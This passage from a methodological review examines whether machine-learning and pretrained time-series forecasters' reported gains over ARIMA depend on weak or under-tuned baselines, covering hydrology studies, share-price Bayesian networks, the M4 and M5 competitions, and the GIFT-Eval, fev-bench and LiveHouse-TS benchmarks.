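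For the direct comparison of methods, Papacharalampous and colleagues ran support vector regression with default settings and one lag. AR(1) also uses only the previous month, so comparing the two comes close to comparing a curve with a straight line, although AR(1) also had a Box-Cox transformation. Neither type of method was consistently better across the 50 series, and they concluded that machine-learning and classical methods were equally competitive. But only the automatic ARFIMA involved a search for better settings, so the set-up favored ARIMA if it favored either side.

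They also tested whether tuning helped and found no consistent benefit. For 12-month rainfall forecasts, tuning mostly made the machine-learning methods less accurate. This is weak evidence about support vector regression because the paper's description of the search must contain a mistake. It says the tuned setting was the number of variables considered at each split, with values from 1 to 5, but support vector regression has no splits. That setting belongs to random forests, which average many decision trees, and the same researchers' next paper lists it for random forests with the same five values. If the software applied those values to γ instead, the search left out everything below 1.

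The number of lags had little effect on support vector regression but a large effect on the neural network, whose forecasts for the same month could differ widely. No number of lags was consistently best for either method.

In that next paper, *Comparison of stochastic and machine learning methods for multi-step ahead forecasting*, Papacharalampous, Tyralis and Koutsoyiannis (2019) used simulated data on a much larger scale. They generated 48,000 series from 12 linear processes, half with 100 values and half with 300, and forecast the last ten values of each. They also forecast the last ten years of 405 river-flow records, each 100 years long.

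For the ARMA processes, which are ARIMA processes without differencing, they gave one ARIMA model the true orders and used auto.arima for another. For the other simulated processes and the rivers, they used automatic ARFIMA. They again left C and ε at their defaults for support vector regression, but tried 15 values of γ, from 2⁻⁸ to 2⁶, and chose one using the last third of the training data. They ran three versions, each with a different rule for choosing the lags. AutoARIMA can try up to 94 models, so support vector regression probably had the smaller search here too.

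The simulated data also favor ARIMA, as the researchers intended. When a series comes from an ARIMA process, no method can have a lower expected squared error than the true model, so that model's error is the best achievable. The ARIMA models had the lowest RMSE, whether their orders were the true ones or chosen automatically. Support vector regression came fairly close. Its best version used the number of lags from an autoregressive model chosen by AIC, so part of its tuning relied on a classical method. The researchers concluded that the two types of method can produce equally useful forecasts.

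Forecasting ten steps ahead makes such a result likely. One of their processes is an AR(1) with φ = 0.7. With an error variance of 1, three forecasts would have these expected errors, as the square root of the mean squared error:

| Forecast | One step ahead | Over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Long-run mean | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Last value repeated | 1.08 | 1.74 |

Always forecasting the mean would be 40% worse than using the true model one step ahead, but only 5% worse over ten steps. The ten-step test therefore can't separate good forecasters from mediocre ones on this process, even with thousands of series.

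The forecast horizon may also have weakened the tuning. For series of 100 values, Papacharalampous and colleagues fitted each candidate to the first 60 and scored it on the next 30. If they made all 30 forecasts from one date, most were so far ahead that any sensible model would forecast close to the mean. The scores would then have been a poor guide to the best γ.

The choice of error measure also affected which methods looked best. The researchers used 18 measures, and one of them, the ratio of the forecasts' standard deviation to that of the actual values, mostly reversed the ranking by accuracy. Adding random noise to ARIMA forecasts gave them a good ratio but made them some of the least accurate in the study. A hydrologist who reported only this ratio could make a poor forecasting method look strong.

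Pritzsche (2015), in *Benchmarking of Classical and Machine-Learning Algorithms*, describes a 2009 simulation by Crone and colleagues that used both linear and non-linear series. On the linear series, a commercial program that combines ARIMA with exponential smoothing beat support vector regression. Support vector regression won on series in which the trend curved or the seasonal swings grew with the level. Taking logarithms first would make those growing swings constant, so ARIMA might recover some of the difference that way. In Pritzsche's own tests on three sets of competition data, support vector regression mostly had the lowest errors, especially with outside variables, but ARIMA was competitive without them.

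### Share prices and cyber-attacks

Lippi and colleagues draw ARIMA as a directed graph, like a Bayesian network, with arrows from past values and past errors to the next value. The Bayesian networks that researchers have tried on share prices differ from ARIMA mainly in using categories instead of numbers and learning from the data where to put the arrows.

*SET and PTTEP Indexes Forecasting using Bayesian Belief Networks* describes fairly clearly how both the Bayesian network and its baselines were set up. The study covers daily values from January 2013 to July 2019 for Thailand's main share index, SET, and for PTTEP, an oil and gas company. To build the network, the researchers converted prices to price-earnings ratios and grouped the ratios into categories in three ways. They then chose the network's structure with the K2 algorithm, which adds arrows between variables one at a time as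 long as they improve a score. The baselines were AR, MA and ARMA models.

The best network used a grouping method called k-means and had an RMSE of 12.73 on the share index, 2.6% lower than the 13.07 of the best baseline, ARMA(3,3). On PTTEP, the network's RMSE was 2.19, 7.1% lower than ARMA(3,2)'s 2.36. The researchers picked the best model on each side by RMSE. If they used the test data to choose, the winning RMSEs are partly luck, and the side with more candidates benefited more.

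The ARMA baselines have a more specific weakness, which is that they involve no differencing, although share prices behave much like a random walk. An undifferenced model tends to pull its forecasts back towards the average of the training data. If the index is a random walk and stands 200 points above its average, an AR(1) model with φ = 0.985 will forecast 0.015 × 200 = 3 points too low. An extra error of about 3 points a day, unrelated to the day's unpredictable movement, would add about 9 to the squared error, enough to account for the whole gap between the two methods on the share index (170.9 − 162.2 = 8.7).

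We can't tell whether the fitted ARMA(3,3) had this problem, but a random walk baseline would have been an easy check. Without one, we don't know whether the network did better than repeating the previous day's value. The price-earnings ratio may also have given the network information about company profits that the ARMA models lacked.

Researchers at Nagoya University reported larger gains on Japanese shares. In *Application of Bayesian Network to stock price prediction*, the network's maximum error was 30% lower than that of AR, MA, ARMA and ARCH models on the Nikkei average and 20% lower on Toyota's share price. (ARCH models describe how the size of the errors changes over time.) The method first uses a network to predict prices that are already known, then builds a second network from the prices and the prediction errors. The second network therefore learns from past errors, as the moving-average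 part of ARIMA does.

However, the maximum error depends on a single day. Suppose one forecaster misses by 1, 1, 1 and 10 on four days and another by 6, 6, 6 and 7. The second forecaster's maximum error is 30% lower, but its average error is almost twice as large (6.25 compared with 3.25). The Japanese figures may reflect a better forecaster or a luckier result on the worst day of the test.

The usual argument for using Bayesian networks on share prices is that classical models assume a normal distribution, which real prices don't follow. Zuo and Kita give this reason for forecasting the Nikkei average with a network in *Stock Prices Prediction by using Bayesian Network*, and the Thai study makes a similar case. But this is not a strong reason to expect better forecasts of the price itself, because for a random walk, the current price is still the forecast with the lowest expected squared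 error, however many extreme steps there are. The shape of the distribution matters more for estimating the chance of a large loss.

Werner, Okutan and colleagues (2018) used ARIMA and Bayesian networks together in *Forecasting Cyberattacks as Time Series with Different Aggregation Granularity*. They forecast the number of attacks on a target with ARIMA, varying the length of the period over which they counted attacks. According to the abstract on CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems, the improvement over baseline forecasts reached more than 86%. They then trained a Bayesian network for each type of attack, and the results supported the ARIMA findings. Since they used the networks to check those findings, their paper isn't evidence that either method forecasts better.

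### Whether the margin depends on the ARIMA search

The table lists the main comparisons and the hepatitis study from the beginning. The Thai shares comparison tests ARIMA against a Bayesian network, and all the others test it against support vector regression.

| Data | Choice of ARIMA orders | Search for the rival | Forecast | Rival's error compared with ARIMA's | Set-up favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
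| Hepatitis E in Shandong | best of nine by BIC, no seasonal term | 256 or more pairs of C and γ, cross-validation | last 30 months | 7% lower | rival |
| Los Angeles traffic (Lippi and colleagues) | seasonal orders from earlier research | C, γ, lookback window and inputs, two validation months | 15 minutes ahead | higher than the Kalman version, lower than the maximum-likelihood version | rival in search, perhaps ARIMA in updating |
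| Greek weather (Papacharalampous and colleagues, 2018) | fixed AR(1), and ARFIMA by AICc | 1 to 21 lags with no selection between them, C and ε fixed | 1 and 12 months | over 12 months, 2% higher than ARFIMA on temperature and 9% lower on rainfall | ARIMA |
| Simulated series (Papacharalampous and colleagues, 2019) | true orders, or automatic by AICc | 15 values of γ, last third of the training data | 10 steps | slightly higher | ARIMA |
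| Thai shares | best ARMA by RMSE, no differencing | best of three groupings by RMSE | daily values | 2.6% and 7.1% lower | rival |

If weak baselines explain the gains, the rival's margin should be larger where the search for an ARIMA model was less thorough. The table fits this only loosely. The rival had lower errors in the two studies whose set-up most clearly favored it, but the largest margin, 9% on Greek rainfall, was against an ARFIMA model chosen by automatic search. The series, horizons and error measures also differ between rows, which makes it hard to compare, for example, the 7% margin on hepatitis with the 7% margin on a share price.

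Comparisons within a study are more useful because the data and the rival stay the same. The Greek study included an ARIMA model with no search and one with an automatic search, so the margin of support vector regression can be worked out against each:

| Forecast | Compared with fixed AR(1) | Compared with automatic ARFIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 12 months | 1% lower | 2% higher |
| Rainfall, 12 months | 11% lower | 9% lower |
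| Rainfall, next month | 25% lower | 13% lower |
| Temperature, next month | 36% higher | 2% higher |

In three of the four cases, support vector regression looks better against the model without a search than against the automatic ARFIMA. The difference is largest for next-month rainfall, where using the automatic ARFIMA cuts support vector regression's margin by about half. For 12-month rainfall, the difference is barely larger than the rounding in the published figures. The exception, next-month temperature, comes from 17 series with one forecast each, so a few unusual months could have produced it. ARFIMA also allows fractional differencing, so some of the difference may come from the wider family of models and not from the search.

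In the traffic study, support vector regression beat one of the two seasonal ARIMA models and lost to the other. A table that recorded only how researchers chose the orders would not distinguish between these two baselines.

Papers that propose a method may also report different results from papers that only compare existing ones. The share-price researchers proposed Bayesian networks and reported that the networks outperformed ARIMA. The hydrologists, who weren't promoting any of their methods, found little difference. But there is an exception even in this small group, since Lippi and colleagues proposed a method and reported that ARIMA beat it.

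These few studies can't establish how often ARIMA baselines are weaker than they should be. Papacharalampous and colleagues (2019) list 32 earlier studies from hydrology and related fields, only 15 of which focused mainly on comparing classical with machine-learning methods. The rest concentrated on neural networks, support vector machines or hybrids, and the researchers add that simple benchmarks were rare in this literature. The comparisons in the table are also historical. They all fitted models to single series and included no global models or pretrained forecasters.

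## How does automatically tuned ARIMA fare in large comparisons and competitions?

In most of the studies so far, the same researchers configured both ARIMA and its rival. In a forecasting competition, each entrant tunes a method they know well and want to see win, and has no control over anyone else's settings. The organizers publish only the training data, so entrants can't pick a configuration by its test error.

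The organizers still have to run the reference methods, which usually include ARIMA. They normally use automatic software, and nobody with a stake in ARIMA checks whether the settings suit the data. The same can happen to machine-learning methods. In the 2018 M4 competition, the organizers ran two neural networks as reference methods and described their architecture as very basic. A competition is therefore better evidence of how the entrants compare with one another than of how far the winner is ahead of ARIMA. The winner's lead also includes some luck, because choosing the best of many entries by test error is like choosing the best of many configurations that way.

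### The dispute over short series

*Statistical and machine learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) started a long debate. It compared eight classical methods with ten machine-learning methods, including support vector regression and several neural networks, on 1,045 monthly series from the M3 competition. The classical methods, including ARIMA, were generally more accurate, both one month ahead and over 18 months.

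Automatic selection set the ARIMA orders. The machine-learning side largely followed an earlier study by Ahmed and colleagues (2010), which used ten-fold cross-validation to choose settings such as the size of a neural network. Both sides had some tuning, so the result can't be explained by one side running entirely on defaults, but the machine-learning search may not have been wide enough.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019), in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, replied that the M3 series were too short for machine learning. (Cerqueira and Soares later worked on MetaARIMA, so they were not opposed to ARIMA.) Each series had 66 to 144 values, the last 18 of which were reserved for testing. With ten lags, the shortest series would give a machine-learning model only 38 training examples.

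To test this, they took 90 series from fields such as health care, physics and economics, and cut each to 1,000 values. They fitted ten methods to the first 18 values of a series, forecast the next value, added the true value to the training data and repeated the process. At every step they ranked the methods by error and averaged the ranks over the 90 series. Plotting the average rank against the amount of training data gives a learning curve for each method.

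For forecasts one step ahead, the classical methods were better up to about the length of the M3 series, and the machine-learning methods overtook them as the series grew. Across all series lengths, a rule-based regression model had the best average rank, 5.11 out of 10, and ARIMA was second with 5.26. For forecasts 18 steps ahead, ARIMA was first with 4.77 and the rule-based model was second with 4.95. At this horizon, machine learning never took a clear lead, and the two groups were about even on long series.

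The comparison between the classical and machine-learning groups depends a lot on one weak classical method, a seasonal naive forecast that came last in both tests. The average one-step rank is 5.62 for the classical group and 5.38 for machine learning, but leaving out the naive forecast lowers the classical average to 5.46 and removes two-thirds of the difference. Cerqueira and colleagues drew the curves with and without this forecast, and were puzzled that it had beaten many machine-learning methods in the 2018 study. One likely reason is that the two studies used the name Naive2 for different forecasts. In the M competitions, Naive2 repeats the last value after adjusting for the season, whereas the 2019 study repeated the value from one season earlier, which is usually a poor guide to the next value.

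### Which side had less tuning?

In their 2019 study, Cerqueira and colleagues tuned the machine-learning methods less thoroughly than ARIMA. For ARIMA, they used R's auto.arima, which can try up to 94 models on a series. They tuned the machine-learning methods by grid search on validation data, but the grids had only 4 to 24 combinations. For random forests, they varied only the number of trees, which mainly affects how noisy the average over the trees is. Every machine-learning method used a fixed lookback window of ten values. ARIMA was the slowest of the ten methods, which they attribute to its automatic search. They acknowledge that their optimization of the machine-learning models "was not as exhaustive".

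This imbalance makes the one-step result more convincing, since the machine-learning methods overtook ARIMA despite a smaller search. The 18-step result is harder to interpret because ARIMA's lead might come from its larger search or from how the machine-learning models produced their forecasts. Those models learned to predict one step and then used their own predictions as inputs for the next 17, so early errors could build up. Cerqueira and colleagues suggest that another multi-step strategy, or more data, might have changed the outcome.

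ARIMA may also have had a smaller handicap. By default, auto.arima uses approximate fits during its search when a series has more than 150 values. This threshold is close to the length of the longest M3 series and to the point where machine learning starts to gain on ARIMA. The approximation probably doesn't explain why machine learning overtakes ARIMA, but it made the ARIMA search rougher just as the machine-learning methods were getting more data.

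The study also can't separate the effects of too little data from those of too little tuning, because it varied the length of the series but not the tuning grids. With only 50 or 100 observations, a larger grid might well have made the machine-learning models worse through overtuning.

### The M4 and M5 competitions

The M4 competition had 100,000 series, most of them yearly, quarterly or monthly. Its main score, the overall weighted average (OWA), averages two error measures after dividing each by the seasonally adjusted naive forecast's value on the same measure. The organizers' automatic ARIMA scored 0.903, so its error was about 10% below the naive forecast's. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a score of 0.821, 9% below ARIMA's, and the second-placed entry scored 0.838, 7% below ARIMA's.

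The top two entries both combined machine learning with classical methods. Smyl's winning entry combined exponential smoothing for each series with a neural network trained on many series. The runner-up averaged the forecasts of classical methods, including auto.arima, using weights that a boosted-tree model had learned from other series. The six entries that used machine learning alone all did worse than a plain average of three exponential smoothing methods, and only one of them beat the naive forecast.

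The complaint that rivals under-tune machine learning doesn't apply to that last result, because the people who entered those six methods chose and tuned them themselves. They may still have tuned them badly, but not from lack of interest in the result. The two leading entries suggest that learning from the whole collection helped most.

Entrants in the 2020 M5 competition forecast daily unit sales at Walmart for 28 days, both for 30,490 product-store pairs and for their totals at various levels. They also had prices and a calendar of events. The winning entry averaged several boosted-tree models, each trained on many series at once. Its error was 22.4% below that of the organizers' best reference forecast, a version of exponential smoothing. The organizers also ran several ARIMA models, none of which beat the exponential smoothing, so the winner's margin over ARIMA was at least as large.

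That margin is much larger than any gain that better ARIMA orders have achieved over automatic selection. But M5 doesn't isolate the reason, because the winner used pooled data, had prices and events as inputs, and was the best of more than 5,000 teams. Only about 7.5% of the teams beat the best reference forecast, so most teams would have done better with a well-chosen classical method.

### GIFT-Eval

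Pretrained forecasters have since shifted the comparison from competitions to standing benchmarks, where developers can add new models at any time. In *GIFT-EVAL*, Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) tested 17 forecasting methods on 23 datasets, in 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. They scored probability distributions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which reduces to the absolute error when a forecast is a single number. They divided each score by that of the seasonal naive forecast, so 1 means equal to it and lower is better.

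The table gives the CRPS of automatic ARIMA and two leading rivals, PatchTST and Moirai-Large. Salesforce researchers built the benchmark and trained PatchTST, a neural network, separately on each dataset. Moirai-Large is Salesforce's own pretrained forecaster.

| Data | AutoARIMA | PatchTST | Moirai-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.811 | 0.563 | 0.593 |
| Economics and finance | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.736 |
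| Energy | 0.863 | 0.652 | 0.626 |
| Health care | 0.631 | 0.679 | 0.686 |
| Nature | 0.710 | 0.404 | 0.378 |
| Sales | 0.483 | 0.367 | 0.406 |
| Transport | 0.790 | 0.506 | 0.502 |
| Web and cloud computing | 0.924 | 0.518 | 0.742 |
| Monthly series only | 0.766 | 0.848 | 0.917 |
| Quarterly series only | 0.823 | 0.835 | 0.788 |
| Yearly series only | 0.942 | 0.848 | 0.775 |

Overall, PatchTST's score was 31% lower (better) than AutoARIMA's, and Moirai-Large's was 27% lower. On monthly series, however, AutoARIMA beat them by 10% and 16%, respectively. It also had the lowest percentage error on monthly data of the models in the main comparison. One pretrained model, Google's TimesFM, had a better monthly CRPS than AutoARIMA, at 0.738, but by less than 4%.

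Some of the overall gap comes from ARIMA's forecast distributions rather than its central forecasts. On percentage error, PatchTST was only about 11% better than AutoARIMA. ARIMA software usually assumes normally distributed errors with a constant spread. If electricity demand is much less predictable in the afternoon than at night, the intervals will be too narrow in the afternoon and too wide at night, whichever ARIMA orders are chosen.

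Aksu and colleagues ran ARIMA in statsforecast with at most 1,000 values from each series and one day of computing per dataset. If ARIMA didn't finish, they substituted the seasonal naive forecast, which scores exactly 1. This substitution may partly explain the web and cloud result, where AutoARIMA scored 0.924, close to the fallback score, while AutoTheta, a much faster classical method, scored 0.738.

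The training data of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai partly overlapped with the test collection, which may have given these pretrained models another kind of advantage. This overlap can't explain why ARIMA was so far behind in general, because PatchTST came first without any pretraining.

The deep-learning models in this benchmark had 15 tuning trials per task, which is more tuning than many baselines get. But the search ranges were wide, with learning rates for most models running from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. Suppose a model does well only if its learning rate falls in the right quarter of that range and two other settings each take the right one of three values. A random trial would then have a 1 in 36 chance of getting all three right, and 15 trials would have about a 34% chance of doing so at least once.

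DeepAR, one of these networks, had a CRPS of 0.969, which was 19% worse than AutoARIMA's. In *fev-bench*, where the researchers trained it with a different toolkit on different tasks, a similar score put it 10% ahead of AutoARIMA. The change of tasks may explain the reversal, but either result alone would make the ranking seem more settled than it is.

### fev-bench

The *fev-bench* collection has 100 tasks, including energy, retail, cloud computing and health. Its summary measure is the skill score, the average percentage by which a method's error is below that of the seasonal naive forecast. The average is geometric, so halving the error on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. These are results from a late-2026 version, with the comparison to AutoARIMA worked out from the skill scores:

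| Forecaster | Skill, MASE | Skill, quantile loss | MASE compared with AutoARIMA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% | 47.3% | 27% lower |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2% | 42.2% | 21% lower |
| TiRex | 30.0% | 42.6% | 21% lower |
| Chronos-Bolt | 26.5% | 38.9% | 17% lower |
| CatBoost | 23.7% | 23.0% | 14% lower |
| PatchTST | 18.4% | 30.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepAR | 17.5% | 29.1% | 7% lower |
| Statistical ensemble | 16.4% | 20.7% | 5% lower |
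| AutoARIMA | 11.6% | 21.3% | – |
| AutoTheta | 11.0% | 5.5% | 1% higher |

The first four are pretrained, and CatBoost is a boosted-tree method. The quantile loss, like CRPS, scores the whole forecast distribution. AutoARIMA did relatively well on this loss, finishing slightly ahead of the ensemble of classical models and far ahead of AutoTheta.

The developers again used statsforecast and kept only the last 1,000 values. They allowed six hours per task and used the seasonal naive forecast for the four tasks on which AutoARIMA took longer. These substitutions made little difference to AutoARIMA's skill on MASE. Leaving out the four tasks would raise it from 11.6% to about 12%. Even if AutoARIMA had matched Chronos-2's average on all four, its skill would have been only 13.1%.

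The cut in history could matter more. A thousand values cover six weeks of hourly data but only three and a half days of five-minute data, so ARIMA had less than a week of five-minute data to learn from. Chronos-2 could use up to 8,192 values. The developers also capped the seasonal period at 200. A day has 288 five-minute steps or 1,440 one-minute steps, so AutoARIMA could not represent a daily cycle with seasonal terms on the 13 tasks at those frequencies. Neither the developers nor Aksu and colleagues report their limits on the ARIMA orders, which were probably statsforecast's defaults. Those limits are a minor concern when the season is missing.

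Reweighting the tasks gives some idea of how much high-frequency data affects the gap. When every frequency group counts equally, the statistical ensemble's skill on quantile loss rises from 20.7% to 23.2%, and that of Chronos-2 falls from 47.3% to 44.1%. Chronos-2's error is then 27% below the ensemble's, rather than 34%. The developers didn't publish the same calculation for AutoARIMA, but AutoARIMA probably benefits similarly.

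Chronos-2 could also use outside variables, which lowered its quantile loss by about 10% on the 42 tasks where such variables change over time. TiRex ignores outside variables, so they don't contribute to its 21% lead over AutoARIMA.

Overlap with the pretraining data doesn't seem to explain the lead either. If a model's developers report that it trained on any part of a task's data, the benchmark replaces its score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model that had not seen the data. Developers reported no overlap for Chronos-2 and one overlapping task for TiRex. Dropping ten tasks that at least one of the main models had trained on left the ranking unchanged, though this check excluded Moirai 2, which had overlap on 28 tasks. These safeguards depend on developers reporting overlap honestly and completely. Most of the benchmark's developers also had a conflict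 of interest because they worked at Amazon, which makes Chronos-2.

### A benchmark on future data

Forecasting values that don't exist yet rules out overlap more directly. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) continuously collects data from public sources and scores each forecast when the outcome arrives. Its main results cover eight pretrained forecasters and four classical methods on ten datasets in June 2026.

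These results are often a poor test of ARIMA, because the benchmark used a fixed ARIMA order instead of an automatic search. The researchers don't give the order. ARIMA's average rank out of 12 was 7.45 by RMSE and 8.70 by both percentage error and CRPS. That made it the best of the four classical methods on every measure, but it was behind most of the pretrained ones. Its ranks varied by domain:

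| Domain | Datasets | RMSE | Percentage error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 1 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Finance | 1 | 6 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| River flow | 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Ocean | 2 | 7.25 | 6 | 9 |
| Weather | 3 | 9 | 9.17 | 9.67 |
| Web traffic | 1 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

ARIMA came fourth by RMSE on air quality, but well behind the top three. Its RMSE for fine-particle pollution in Shanghai was 15.3, compared with 11.4 for the third-placed method and 10.8 for the best. This was only one dataset, and ARIMA ranked ninth on it by percentage error.

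In the weather results, the ARIMA baseline probably had no suitable seasonal terms. On two hourly temperature series for Shanghai, its RMSE was 2.62 and 3.10, compared with 1.37 and 1.50 for the seasonal naive forecast. Seasonal ARIMA can match the seasonal naive forecast, so a model with suitable seasonal terms would be unlikely to have about twice the error. On the first series, TimesFM-2.5 had an RMSE of 0.99, which is 62% below ARIMA's but only 28% below the seasonal naive forecast's. Computing time doesn't justify omitting the seasonal terms, since each forecast used just 336 hours of history, and AutoARIMA can handle a series of that length with a period of 24.

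The CRPS ranks need more caution. On the Bitcoin price, Chronos-2 and the pretrained model TabPFN-TS had the same percentage error, 1.0%, and Chronos-2 had the lower RMSE, but its CRPS was 0.112, compared with 0.010 for TabPFN-TS. The other methods show the same split. Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and the four classical methods scored around 0.1, while the other five pretrained models scored between 0.008 and 0.018. Wen and colleagues take this gap as a sign that models such as Chronos-2 estimate their own uncertainty poorly, but it seems more likely that the scores were scaled differently. In a later snapshot of the same leaderboard, Chronos-2 came first by CRPS.

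If there was such a scaling problem, ARIMA's CRPS can be compared only with the scores in its own group. Within that group, the fixed ARIMA had a lower CRPS than TimesFM-2.5 on six of the ten datasets and than Chronos-2 on three. That is respectable for a model without any search, although it did much worse than both on the two Shanghai temperature series.

### Are the margins larger than the gains from tuning ARIMA?

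On the M1, M3 and tourism series, MetaARIMA improved on AutoARIMA by 3% to 4% on average and by just under 8% at most. If better tuning lowered AutoARIMA's MASE in *fev-bench* by 8%, which is a generous allowance, Chronos-2's error would still be 21% lower than AutoARIMA's, TiRex's 14% lower and CatBoost's 6% lower. PatchTST and DeepAR would lose their leads, so their results don't show that a neural network trained for the task beats a well-tuned ARIMA.

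The same allowance would remove nearly all of the M4 winner's 9% lead, though the average gain would leave a lead of about 6%. The M5 lead would shrink to about 16%. On monthly competition series, MetaARIMA's better choice of orders already removed between about half and all of Chronos-2's small lead over AutoARIMA.

Pretrained forecasters therefore have a clear lead on broad collections with many daily, hourly and more frequent series. No known gain from choosing better ARIMA orders is large enough to explain it. Their lead on monthly and quarterly data is small or uncertain. Most of the older comparisons with support vector regression used data at these low frequencies or single short series, so the benchmark results can't show whether ARIMA was a fair baseline in those studies.

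The 8% allowance comes only from monthly, quarterly and yearly data. ARIMA might gain more at high frequencies, where the benchmarks cut its history and left out long seasons. Forecasters can represent a long season without a large seasonal ARIMA by adding sine and cosine waves as outside variables in a dynamic regression. For five-minute data, a few pairs of waves with a period of one day can replace a seasonal term at lag 288, and the model fits much faster. None of the three benchmarks reported such a model as a baseline, so we still don't know how much of the high-frequency gap comes from the restrictions on ARIMA.

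## Do published gains survive when the simple baseline is tuned again?

Researchers can measure how much of a model's published lead depended on a weak baseline by retuning the baseline and leaving the model's results unchanged. Two groups have done this with linear relatives of ARIMA, on datasets where papers had reported clear gains for neural forecasters. The neural forecasters' lead mostly disappeared or shrank to a few percent, though not on every dataset.

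### Autoregression with a long lookback window

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, tested models on seven datasets that are common benchmarks for neural forecasters. One contains hourly electricity use, another hourly road traffic, and a third weather variables recorded every ten minutes. The other four, known as ETT, contain readings from electrical transformers. ETTh1 and ETTh2 are hourly, and ETTm1 and ETTm2 are 15-minute versions of the same records. Forecasting the next 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps of each dataset gives 28 tasks, but the ETT tasks overlap a lot.

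They fitted a linear autoregression with an automatic procedure called Auto-AR, which has three steps:

1. Apply the KPSS test to each series in a dataset, and difference them all once if most of them need it.
2. Choose the number of past values by BIC, up to a maximum that was usually 512.
3. Estimate the coefficients by maximizing the likelihood of all the series together.

Such long lookback windows are practical because the procedure leaves out moving-average terms and runs on a graphics processor. The whole search took about 0.2 hours of processor time, while a single run of fine-tuning a leading pretrained forecaster (training it further on the task's own data) took at least 0.7 hours.

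Averaged over the 28 tasks, RMSE was 0.896 for AutoARIMA and 0.551 for Auto-AR. Xu and colleagues also ran a plain autoregression with a long lookback window, no differencing and no tuning, and its RMSE was 0.556. Replacing AutoARIMA with this plain model cut the error by 38%, and adding automatic selection cut it by only another 0.9%. The AutoARIMA they describe considered at most five past values, in line with the usual default cap, so widening the range of models mattered far more than searching carefully within it.

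Differencing made little difference because a long autoregression can imitate it. If each change is half the previous change plus an error, then

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = 0.5\,(y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}) + \varepsilon_t \quad\text{is the same as}\quad y_t = 1.5\,y_{t-1} - 0.5\,y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

so an undifferenced model with one extra lag can learn the same rule, given enough data to estimate the coefficients precisely. The tests called for one difference on every dataset, yet on ETTm1 the plain model and Auto-AR had the same squared errors to three decimals at all four horizons. Nearly all of the 0.9% must have come from the electricity, traffic and weather data.

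### Was it the lookback window?

AutoARIMA and the plain autoregression differ both in their lookback windows and in whether they pool data across series. AutoARIMA was local, with a separate model for each series. The autoregression must be global, with one set of coefficients for all the series in a dataset, because Xu and colleagues list only 513 parameters for it (512 lags and a constant). Separate models for the 862 traffic series would need over 440,000. Some of the 38% could therefore come from pooling the data.

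The experiments by Moretti and colleagues suggest that pooling was not the main reason. On the same kinds of data, pooling helped their linear autoregression slightly on traffic but made it worse on electricity and weather. The largest effect was on weather, where RMSE rose by only about 9%.

The missing daily cycle is a more likely explanation. Xu and colleagues describe AutoARIMA by its non-seasonal orders alone. Five lags cover five hours of hourly data or 75 minutes of 15-minute data, whereas 512 lags cover three weeks or more than five days. The autoregression can look up the same time yesterday without having any seasonal terms. The table gives the RMSE on the ETT data, averaged over the four horizons and worked out from the published squared errors:

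| Data | AutoARIMA | Autoregression with long lookback | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.839 | 0.629 | 25% |
| ETTh2 | 0.641 | 0.582 | 9% |
| ETTm1 | 1.087 | 0.596 | 45% |
| ETTm2 | 0.580 | 0.499 | 14% |

This AutoARIMA was weak on the traffic data, where its squared errors were between 2.00 and 2.14. Each series was scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training data, so always forecasting 0, the training average, should give a squared error of about 1 if the test data behave similarly. Repeating the last value has an expected squared error of 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between that value and the one being forecast. With a strong daily cycle, ρ is positive at some hours and negative at others, and it averages roughly zero over whole days, which gives an error of about 2. AutoARIMA was therefore about as inaccurate as repeating the last value, and its squared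 error was about twice that expected from always forecasting the average.

Most of the 38% therefore seems to come from ignoring seasonality, as it did for the fixed models in the MetaARIMA experiments. A seasonal ARIMA with a period of 24, or a dynamic regression with sine and cosine waves, might have recovered much of it on the hourly data. Xu and colleagues tested neither, so their results show that five consecutive lags are far too few, but not that an autoregression needs hundreds.

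Such long windows also need a lot of data. Under BIC, an extra coefficient is worth adding if it cuts the error variance by roughly ln(n)/n, where n is the number of observations. ETTh1 has about 8,000 training examples for each of seven series, so n is about 56,000, and a cut of 0.02% is enough. For the 126 months of hepatitis data before the test period, the required cut is 3.8%, and a model with 512 lags would have four times as many coefficients as there are observations. Auto-AR is a better baseline for large, high-frequency datasets, but it is of little use for the short monthly series in many comparisons with support vector regression.

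### What was left of the pretrained forecasters' lead

Xu and colleagues note that most papers on pretrained forecasters made a full comparison with only one linear baseline, DLinear. This is a network with a single linear layer, and it became popular in 2022 after it beat the transformers of the time. Its average RMSE on the 28 tasks was 0.567, so even the untuned autoregression was 2% better. The table shows how the choice of baseline changes the apparent gain for five pretrained forecasters:

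| Pretrained forecaster | Average RMSE | Compared with AutoARIMA | Compared with DLinear | Compared with Auto-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM (larger version) | 0.538 | 40% lower | 5.1% lower | 2.4% lower |
| S²IP-LLM | 0.545 | 39% lower | 3.9% lower | 1.1% lower |
| MOMENT | 0.550 | 39% lower | 3.0% lower | 0.2% lower |
| GPT4TS | 0.555 | 38% lower | 2.1% lower | 0.7% higher |
| CALF | 0.568 | 37% lower | 0.2% higher | 3.1% higher |

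All five models look like major advances over AutoARIMA, but the best is 2.4% better than Auto-AR, a tuned autoregression, and two are worse. GPT4TS is the clearest case of a gain that didn't survive, since it beats DLinear but loses to Auto-AR.

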